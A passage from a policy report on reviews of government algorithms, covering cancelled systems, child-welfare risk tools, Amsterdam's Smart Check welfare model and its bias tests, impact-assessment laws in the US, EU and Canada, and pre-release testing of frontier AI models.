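| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
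| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because most systems were withdrawn for several reasons. They describe policing better than child welfare, because 32 of the systems were for policing and justice and only five were for child protection. About half of the 32 involved facial recognition. Legal action includes lawsuits and nine bans by city councils.

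Half of the systems were already in use when governments cancelled them. Another nine ended after a pilot, three during development, and 18 through a ban or moratorium that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. The recorded reasons for cancellation do not include ethics review before use. The closest is critical government review, but the examples are mostly investigations by bodies such as privacy commissioners and inspectors general.

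Redden and colleagues did not collect a matched set of systems that stayed in use, so their counts cannot show what causes a cancellation. Critical media investigations preceded 39% of the cancellations. If journalists had also criticised 39% of similar systems still in use, there would be no visible link between criticism and cancellation, whereas a figure of only 5% would make criticism look much more important.

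The search method also favours public disputes, because a system that journalists exposed is easier to find in news stories than one an official quietly switched off. The researchers acknowledge that their list may be incomplete. Even in a well-documented case, it can be hard to establish why a tool was stopped. The researchers present New Zealand as an example of a government responding to criticism, but nothing in the dated record there indicates that the reviewers' objections led to the minister's order.

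### Whether reviewed tools lasted longer

| Tool | Ethics review | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's models | Two, commissioned by the ministry | Never used on live cases |
| Allegheny's hotline tool | One, by members of the team that won the contract | In use since 2016 |
| Hello Baby | Two, by outside experts | In use since 2020 |
| Denmark's Decision Support | One, by its developers | Stopped after a pilot on 208 cases |
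| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | None known | Ended in 2017, after about two years |
| AURA, Los Angeles | None known | Dropped after a pilot |
| Safety at Screening Tool, Oregon | None known | Ended in 2022, after about four years |
| Gladsaxe's model | None known | Never used |

Two of the four tools with a published ethics review are still in use, compared with none of the four without one. This is very weak evidence that reviews help tools stay in use. The two still in use belong to one county and share developers, and the last four tools in the table were included because agencies withdrew them. A fair comparison would start with every tool that agencies considered in a given year, reviewed or not, and follow them all.

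Allegheny's tools may have lasted partly because they were better designed. The withdrawn models in Illinois and Los Angeles were built to predict deaths and other tragedies, while Allegheny's predicts foster placement. Los Angeles has kept its second model, which, like Allegheny's, predicts removal. Allegheny had chosen to predict placement before Dare and Gambrill finished their review, so the review probably had little influence on that choice.

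Money and staff also seem to have mattered. Allegheny already had linked records from several agencies, and it spent about $1.19 million on the hotline tool. When it found that faulty database queries had produced wrong scores, it corrected them and let researchers study the consequences. Illinois had a smaller contract with an outside supplier and ended the programme when the predictions failed. An agency with the money to commission an ethics review is more likely to have the staff to maintain a model.

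Stable leadership may be just as important, because officials who did not choose a tool have less reason to defend it. A new director ended the Illinois programme, and a new minister stopped New Zealand's study. Oregon was about to hire its eighth child-welfare director in six years when it replaced its tool.

Favourable ethics reviews did not save the projects in New Zealand or Denmark, and Allegheny's did not prevent the scrutiny by journalists and the Justice Department that the Associated Press described. A review might still have helped Allegheny withstand criticism, since it could quote its reviewers' approval. That would fit the events of 2022, when Oregon gave up its tool after reporting about Allegheny's, while Allegheny kept its own. But Allegheny had also published an outside evaluation of what happened to real families, which answered the charge of racial bias more directly than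 a philosopher's approval from before the launch.

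## Amsterdam: a welfare-fraud model dropped after an extensive review

Smart Check was Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. It went through almost every kind of review before the city dropped it, unlike the tools dropped by Illinois, Los Angeles and Oregon, which had no published ethics review. Between 2019 and 2023 the city took outside advice on the model, assessed its effect on human rights, tested and corrected it for bias, and consulted people on benefits. The city then tried the model on live applications, could not rule out discrimination, and so abandoned it.

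### An explainable model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank records or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main article from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The Smart Check model was meant to take over this first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations.

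Amsterdam also wanted to protect applicants from debt, because people who receive too much have to repay the excess (Trouw, *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*, 2025). The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender and nationality, and they avoided postcodes because postcodes can stand in for ethnicity.

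They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which scores each fact separately and adds up the scores, so staff can see how much each fact contributed. A total above 0.56 marked the application for investigation. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, point out that the calculation behind each score is still opaque, so an applicant could learn that her housing history had raised her total but not easily find out why. They also found no explanation of why the city needed machine learning when simple rules would have been easier to explain.

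The training data had a weakness that became important later. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of people on benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the labelling involved subjective judgement.

### Approval from experts and opposition from benefit recipients

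The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also completed a privacy assessment and a human-rights assessment similar to the one the EU later included in its AI Act.

In autumn 2021, about two years after design work began, officials first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and interest-group representatives that advised the city on welfare. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council said the city should stop the project.

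openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, lists its reasons. The council thought that treating a person's year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate when few applications contained irregularities, and it objected to the lack of transparency and democratic control. Its letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so the share of applications it was meant to find was higher, but the city would still have scored every applicant to find a minority.

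The developers responded by removing age and some other variables. This effect of consultation is well documented, because the council objected to a particular variable and the final model did not use it. But the city did not accept the council's main recommendation, and the council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported the idea.

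Amsterdam's elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

### Bias before and after reweighting

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The analysts then calculated the share of all applicants in each group whom the model had wrongly flagged. They also ran the same test on the caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do before adopting a model.

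| Stage | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged 30% more often; non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones | Men wrongly flagged 14% more often |
| Model after reweighting | Rates nearly equal | Men still wrongly flagged more often |
| Live pilot | Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often | Women wrongly flagged 22% more often |

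The team knew that the project would end if it could not correct the bias against migrants. It used reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. Suppose 60 of 100 past files on non-Western applicants contained a real problem, compared with 50 of 100 on Western applicants. The team could count each non-Western file with a problem as about 0.92 of a file and each one without a problem as 1.125. It would adjust the Western files in the opposite direction, so that both groups appeared to have 55 problems per 100 files. The model would then have less reason to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

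The correction worked on the test data. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its public Algorithm Register entry on the model, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still includes both claims.

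The team had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned officials about this kind of problem. He argued that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against those in certain districts, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

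### Why the model could not be fair by every measure

The city had to choose among several definitions of fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated four of them for the model before reweighting.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
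| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the last measure was more about the model's efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible for a compulsory investigation, but a Dutch applicant could reasonably object if a flag on her was weaker evidence than a flag on someone else.

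The measures conflict because the recorded share of applicants with a real problem differed between the groups. The figures in the table imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants in these data had nothing wrong. Suppose the city adjusts the model until it wrongly flags 14% of all applicants in each group. It then flags 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing wrong (14 out of every 53) and 35% of the non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong (14 out of every 40). The model meets the city's standard, but an innocent non-Dutch applicant is still more likely to face an investigation than an innocent Dutch applicant.

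In Amsterdam, reweighting narrowed the gap in wrongly flagged applicants but substantially widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. No model that wrongly flags anyone could satisfy all four measures here, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the problem when it calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

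### The live pilot

The city ran the pilot between April and August 2023. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. On the application form, the city told people about the model and let them opt out, but nobody did. To avoid relying too heavily on the model, staff checked each flagged application against a list of six questions before deciding whether to send it to an investigator.

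The bias was now reversed. The model wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, as caseworkers had done before. The reporters also found that it wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. In its evaluation, the city concluded that the model selected applications better than the manual process and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the chance of finding a real problem barely changed. The pilot could not resolve this conflict because the model had replaced the caseworkers' first screening, leaving no caseworker decisions from the same months for comparison. The city could have compared the two directly by randomly assigning half the applications to caseworkers, much as the Colorado trial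 showed scores for a random half of families.

Real problems were much more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, which would explain the large number of flags. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

### Why equal error rates did not last

A correction that works on past data can fail on new applicants even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model flags everyone with at least four past addresses. In the past data, it flags 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B. Half of the flags in group A and two-thirds of those in group B are correct. The model therefore wrongly flags 100 people in each group, which is fair by Amsterdam's measure.

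Rents then change, and people in group A move more often while people in group B move less. Among the next 1,000 applicants in each group, 320 in group A and 240 in group B have at least four addresses. If the share of correct flags in each group stays the same, the model now wrongly flags 160 people in group A, twice as many as the 80 in group B.

This may not have happened in Amsterdam. The people who judged the flags may also have applied different standards in the pilot and the earlier test, or the differences may have been partly due to chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of women and men applied, a 22% gap would mean the model wrongly flagged about 110 women and 90 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. In its own account, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive.

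### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He argued that it risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), announced he was stopping the project. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to test and refine the model. The elected council endorsed the alderman's decision in April 2024.

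The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The true total is uncertain because existing teams did much of the work.

Groot Wassink's official reason was that the city could not exclude bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, vice-chair of the Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can do that, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. What Works set a limit for precision in advance in England, but the city does not appear to have done the same for bias. Politics also mattered. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, officials ended the project as political pressure mounted, and Groot Wassink later said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased model.

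### Whether the review worked

In the review's favor, it stopped a flawed tool before the city adopted it. The analysts found the first bias before any applicant faced consequences, and the second after fewer than 1,600 applications. Allegheny County, by contrast, discovered faulty scores only after it had put its tool into regular use. Amsterdam also stopped despite having spent half a million euros on the project.

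The Participation Council had told the city to stop 20 months before it did, partly because the council feared discrimination. IJmker thought the city could have spent the money on staff to meet people in person. She also worried that the many protocols had kept politicians from discussing whether profiling applicants was justified at all. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

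The bias tests worked as the city intended, but they could not resolve the council's objection that scoring every applicant was disproportionate. If the pilot had shown equal error rates, the city would probably have continued despite that objection. According to openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the model's development. That is fair for the choice of variables, but the recipients had no power over whether the project went ahead.

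More safeguards might not have changed their minds. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not overcome recipients' basic opposition. Recipients in Amsterdam have since lost their formal advisory body, the Participation Council. The city council decided to repeal the regulation that established it, on a proposal dated 12 December 2023 (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). No public record appears to connect this decision with the dispute over Smart Check.

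After stopping the model, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, thought the city had avoided dealing with this bias by treating the matter as closed when the pilot ended. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The city promised a report on bias in its human decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

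## Legal duties to assess impact before use

Amsterdam tested Smart Check more thoroughly than the law required. Other agencies may do only what a law or funder requires. In the United States, the federal government now pays states to build child-welfare models without requiring an independent ethics review. The European Union's duty to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights will apply from December 2027. Canada has required a scored assessment since 2020, but only for federal systems, and its provinces run child protection. Studies of such duties have found low compliance and little direct evidence that the duties change systems.

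### The federal case for predictive models

In its March 2026 brief, ACF argues that most American agencies still rely on questionnaires with fixed weights, which are slow to complete and predict poorly. It describes automated models as more accurate, more consistent and much cheaper to run. It also cites randomised trials and other studies as evidence that the models could make children safer, save staff time and reduce disparities.

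The evidence from Colorado and Allegheny gives these claims some support, but it comes mostly from tools that help staff decide which reports to investigate. ACF lists a much wider range of uses, which it says "include or could include" assigning staff, recruiting foster carers and matching them with children. A trial at a hotline provides little evidence about whether a model can choose a good foster home.

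ACF has also urged some caution. An internal ACF report, described in Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026), concludes that the tools' benefits outweigh their risks, but that the tools cannot replace a strong workforce and that agencies must be open about how the tools work. Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America, told Route Fifty that a tool would not fix everything that leads to poor decisions while the field is so short of workers.

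On 28 May 2026 the Administration for Children and Families (ACF) offered states $6 million to pilot predictive analytics. Alex Adams, the assistant secretary in charge of the agency, said in *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics* (2026) that counties had tested promising uses and that the government wanted to extend them to whole states.

### What the grant notice requires

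The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) sets out the conditions. Only state, territorial and tribal agencies could apply, for between $400,000 and $600,000 each over three years. Recipients must design, test and introduce a model, involve families and community groups in its design and oversight, and monitor it afterwards. The monitoring plan must cover how the agency will adjust the model's weights, whether its risk thresholds suit the area, and when staff may override a score.

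The notice does not require an independent ethics review or an impact assessment.

| Form of review | What the notice requires |
|---|---|
| Ethics review | None, though experience with ethical questions earns points |
| Research-ethics committee | A form on protecting human subjects, on which the agency may declare itself exempt |
| Privacy or impact assessment | A plan for protecting confidential information, but no assessment of harms to families |
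| Performance trial | Testing, validation and evaluation, with no pass mark and no outside evaluator |
| Community consultation | Involvement of families and community groups, with no power to refuse |

The strongest check is that the Children's Bureau, the part of ACF that runs the programme, must approve each agency's plans before work begins. The bureau could use this power to require an ethics review. But it is also responsible for the programme's success, and it will approve plans when an agency may not yet have a model to examine.

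Ethics counted for little in the scoring of applications. Forty of the 120 possible points were for the experience and capacity of the applicant's team, and ethics and equity were one of nine items under that heading. The evaluation plan was worth 10 points. An agency could earn another 10 by joining A Home for Every Child, a federal campaign to have at least one foster home for every child who needs one.

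Agencies also cannot spend the money on diversity, equity, inclusion or accessibility activities, including related research, to the extent that the law and the courts allow this restriction. Yet the same notice calls for applicants to show experience in "bias mitigation". It does not specify whether comparing a model's errors across racial groups counts as permitted bias mitigation or prohibited equity research. A cautious agency might fund that comparison itself or skip it. Skipping it would be a serious loss, because Allegheny decided to exclude race from its model after such a comparison, and Amsterdam found both of its model's biases in the same way.

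The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists ethical review and independent evaluation among the steps in developing its hotline tool, so the Administration for Children and Families had a precedent for requiring both.

### The ten recipients and their plans

In August 2026 ACF awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to test predictive analytics in child welfare. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists them as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. The projects were to start on 30 September. In StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*, Adams said the agency had received 21 applications. He said some projects will help staff sort hotline calls, and others concern foster placements, finding children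 permanent homes, or paperwork.

Nebraska has one of the broadest plans, a statewide platform called TRACK that will combine data from several sources to identify children at higher risk "before a crisis occurs", according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). If TRACK scores families nobody has reported, it will raise the same question about consent as the plans in New Zealand and Gladsaxe. The state will write its own framework for ethical use as part of the project. It also intends to build and maintain the models itself, which should avoid the secrecy that Nash objected to in Los Angeles.

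Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) described the state's award only in general terms. The department has since said it will build an algorithm to match foster children with families by learning from placements that went well, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). Staff will review each match and can reject it. The department does need help placing children, since 228 of them spent more than 23 hours in one of its offices in 2025. But the past data show only how a child fared in the home staff chose, not how the same child would have fared elsewhere. An ethics reviewer would also want to know what the department counts as a successful placement.

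The grants may turn out to be a smaller source of money than federal reimbursement. Adams pointed out that any state can already claim back half of certain costs of predictive models from the federal government. The conditions in the grant notice bind only the ten grant recipients.

### Rules for the federal government's own systems

Federal agencies have stricter rules for the AI they use themselves. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set these rules in a 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. They cover "high-impact" AI, which the National Law Review describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect someone's rights, liberties, privacy or safety.

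An agency with such a system must test it before use, write an impact assessment, monitor it for harm, train the staff who use it and keep it under human oversight. It must also offer people a remedy or appeal, and pause or stop any system that does not comply, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Most of the child-welfare reviews lack this power to stop a system, although in the federal case the agency exercises it over itself.

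An agency can waive a requirement, but it has to track the waiver, report it to OMB and disclose it publicly, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with written reasons.

The memo governs federal agencies, so it does not apply to a state that builds a model with a federal grant. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes ACF, sets out procedures in its *Compliance Plan for OMB M-25-21* (2025) for identifying its own high-impact AI and ending uses that do not comply. HHS did not make those practices a condition of the child-welfare grants.

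Even if the memo covered states, an agency could dispute whether a score is a "principal basis" for a decision. Adams told StateScoop that every funded project was for "decision support, not decision making", and an agency could use that description to argue that a score is only one factor among several. The argument would be weak for a tool like Allegheny's, where a high score sets the default to an investigation, and stronger for one like Douglas County's, where caseworkers mostly kept to their own view.

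### The EU's fundamental-rights impact assessment

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts a similar duty into law. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess a "high-risk" AI system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, rather than on the company that built it. It covers public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

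A city that wants to score welfare applicants, as Amsterdam did, would have to describe how its staff will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups the system is likely to affect. It would also have to identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, explain how people will oversee the system, and plan what to do if the harm occurs, including how applicants can complain. It would have to send the results to the national authority that supervises AI and update them when the facts change. As a public body, the city would also have to put a summary in an EU database.

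The city does not need the authority's approval. The article sets no limit on acceptable harm and does not require an outside reviewer or consultation with the people affected.

It is unclear whether the duty covers a tool used at a child-abuse hotline. The Act lists high-risk uses, and the closest entry for a welfare agency is AI that evaluates people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services. Smart Check would probably fall under it. A programme like Hello Baby might too, because its score determines which families are offered intensive help. But a hotline score helps an agency decide whether to investigate a family, which is hard to describe as eligibility for a service. The Act could therefore cover the voluntary programme more clearly than compulsory hotline screening, where a wrong score is likely to do more harm.

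Data-protection law fills part of this gap. Since 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required an assessment before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. Article 27 does not list this question, which was the one on which Amsterdam's Participation Council most disagreed with the city. If a high risk remains despite the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the data-protection authority, which can prohibit the processing. An Article 27 assessment only has to add what an existing data-protection assessment does not cover.

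The rights assessment was due to become compulsory on 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed that year moved the date for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so nobody can yet measure the duty's effect.

### Canada's questionnaire, from points to duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making links specific duties to an impact assessment. It applies to federal departments that use software to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them, such as whether to grant a visa or benefits.

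A department first completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, at the start of design work. In the current version, 65 questions measure risk. They cover, for example, whether the people affected are vulnerable, whether a decision can be reversed, how long its effects last, and where the data come from. Another 41 cover mitigation, such as consultation and checks on data quality. Each answer carries points.

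The tool then adds up the two sets separately. It takes 15% off the risk score only if the department earns at least 80% of the possible mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level, from I to IV, and each level carries its own duties.

| Level | Share of possible risk points | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
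| I | Up to 25% | None | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | 26% to 50% | At least one reviewer | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | 51% to 75% | At least one reviewer | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Over 75% | At least two reviewers | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Higher levels also bring stronger duties to explain decisions, train staff and plan for failures. The department must complete the questionnaire again before launch and publish the final result.

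The deduction can move a system to a lower level with looser requirements. Suppose a department's system scores 55% for risk, which is level III. If the department reports enough safeguards to earn 80% of the mitigation points, the score falls to about 47% (0.55 × 0.85) and the system drops to level II. It may then decide cases without a person, and nobody senior has to approve it. With 79% of the mitigation points, the system would stay at level III. Departments answer the questions themselves, and one near a boundary has a strong reason to describe its safeguards generously.

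The directive still requires a review of any system at level II or above, which the American grants and Article 27 do not. The department chooses the reviewer, who may come from another government body, so the review need not be more independent than Dare and Gambrill's was. But the department must publish at least a summary of the review.

### How often organisations comply

In 2024 Joanna Redden, who had led the study of 61 cancelled systems, launched a register that listed 303 automated tools in Canada's federal government. Departments had published only 18 impact assessments. The comparison overstates non-compliance, because many of the 303 tools make no decisions about individuals or are older than the directive. But each department decides for itself whether a tool is within the directive's scope, and the public cannot easily check the tools it leaves out.

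The published assessments are also poor evidence of what the assessment process changed. They generally give a department's final answers but not its original design. A form may record that a person reviews every refusal, but a reader cannot tell whether the department added that step because of the questionnaire or had always planned it.

New York City's hiring law provides a clearer test of compliance. Since July 2023, the city has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit with an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial or ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep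 using a tool after publishing a low one.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer can decide that its tool does not "substantially assist or replace" human judgement and is therefore exempt. The term "principal basis" could give an American agency the same kind of exemption.

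Weak enforcement made this worse. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer-protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

American federal agencies have a mixed record too. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2022) found public evidence that agencies had met only some of the requirements in two executive orders and a statute on AI, fewer than 40% of the total. One of those orders, on trustworthy AI in government, is among the policies that ACF cites in support of its child-welfare grants.

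The 2025 memo set a firmer deadline, requiring agencies to comply by 3 April 2026 or stop using the system. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some, including the Labor Department, NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had met the requirements. Others were still finishing, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Some agencies had reclassified systems so that the requirements no longer applied. Reclassification may be correct, but it can also be the easiest way to comply, and it leaves the system unchanged.

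Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008) suggests why the same duty has different effects in different places. It compares two US departments that had to write privacy impact assessments for their plans to put radio chips in travel documents. The Department of Homeland Security took its assessment more seriously than the State Department, whose assessment was very short. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute much of the difference to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff, a leader with some independence and links to outside critics. Two cases can't rule out other explanations, but theirs fits Amsterdam, where analysts had both the skill to find bias and permission to report it.

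### Whether an assessment needs candour to work

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst gives a more general reason to expect weak effects. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he says that requiring these assessments has two purposes. The first is to make an organisation think about harm while it can still change the design. The second is to produce a record of what it decided and why, so that regulators and the public can learn from it.

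The first purpose depends on the organisation's good faith. Its staff know the data, the design choices and the alternatives they rejected, and outsiders usually learn only what the staff write down. A regulator can check that every question has been answered but can't easily tell whether the answers are complete. The organisation also has reasons to withhold information, since a frank account of possible harm could delay the project or help someone sue. Selbst expects many companies to turn the duty into routine paperwork, as earlier research found they had done with other laws that let firms define compliance. Laws on frontier AI models have the same problem because they also rely on developers' own assessments.

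Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that even a sincere assessor has to choose which effects to measure, and that these "impacts" may differ from the harms people experience. Amsterdam corrected its model for nationality but missed a bias against parents because nobody had chosen to look for it. Metcalf and colleagues propose giving affected people and outside experts a say in which effects are measured.

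The child-welfare record supports Selbst's doubts about the first purpose. New Zealand's ministry wrote its own privacy assessment, and the team behind Denmark's Decision Support rated the remaining risk to families as low to medium. The team may have been sincere, but its assessment did not prevent the tool from overestimating the risk to older children.

Selbst nevertheless favours requiring assessments, because even a half-hearted one can record what an organisation knew and claimed at the time. If the organisation later turns out to have ignored an obvious risk, a court or journalist can compare its claims with the facts. Environmental law in the United States has worked this way since 1970. Federal agencies must describe a major project's environmental effects before they approve it, and opponents can ask a court to reject an inadequate description. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that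 the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so a court cannot use it to forbid a project merely because the project is harmful.

In Britain, a legal duty led to a test of facial recognition software that the police had not planned, but only after someone sued. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in court. The force had written a data-protection assessment, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal found it inadequate because it was based on the mistaken assumption that the force was respecting people's right to privacy. The judges also held that the force had not done enough to check the software for racial or sexual bias, as equality law required. The force suspended its use of the technology and resumed in 2022, and the National Physical Laboratory later tested the software's accuracy across demographic groups.

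Such a challenge requires a detailed, public document and someone with the legal right and the money to use it. Families under investigation rarely have the money, and many do not know that an agency has scored them. The EU will publish only summaries, although anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to the national authority.

Recipients of the American grants will report to the Administration for Children and Families every six months and produce material for other agencies on what they learned. The notice does not require a state to publish its model's variables, its error rates or the alternatives it rejected. Chouldechova and colleagues could correct Allegheny's accuracy figures in public because the county had published the originals, and the ACLU needed the county's training data and model weights for its audit. In the ten new pilots, outsiders may have to request that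 information under each jurisdiction's public-records law.

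## Reviews of frontier AI models before release

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable when released, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers test these models before release, and government institutes and outside organisations also test some of them, but the developer nearly always makes the final decision on release. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks, and called for mandatory national requirements.

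### Who reviews a model, and who can stop it

| Form of review | Who chooses the reviewer | Access to the model | What the public sees | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | The developer | Full | A report on each major model | The developer |
| UK and US government institutes | The institute, if the developer agrees to take part | Negotiated; sometimes includes versions without safeguards | Some joint reports and summaries | The developer |
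| Outside evaluators | Usually the developer | From a short test of an early version to access like an employee's | Varies by agreement | The developer |
| EU AI Act | Mostly the developer | Regulators can demand access | Little; the main report goes to the regulator | The developer at first; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's frontier AI law | The law requires no outside reviewer | None required | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The developer |

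Most large developers test their models under their own written safety policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they set times for testing, call for tests designed not to underestimate what a model can do, and include conditions for halting development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

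The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the company also needs safeguards during development. An internal group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

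These thresholds resemble the pass mark that What Works set in England, but a frontier model that crosses one has not failed, as a model that missed the English mark had. Instead, the company has to add safeguards and then judge for itself whether they are good enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then released Astra with stronger safeguards, as its policy allows.

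Developers have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

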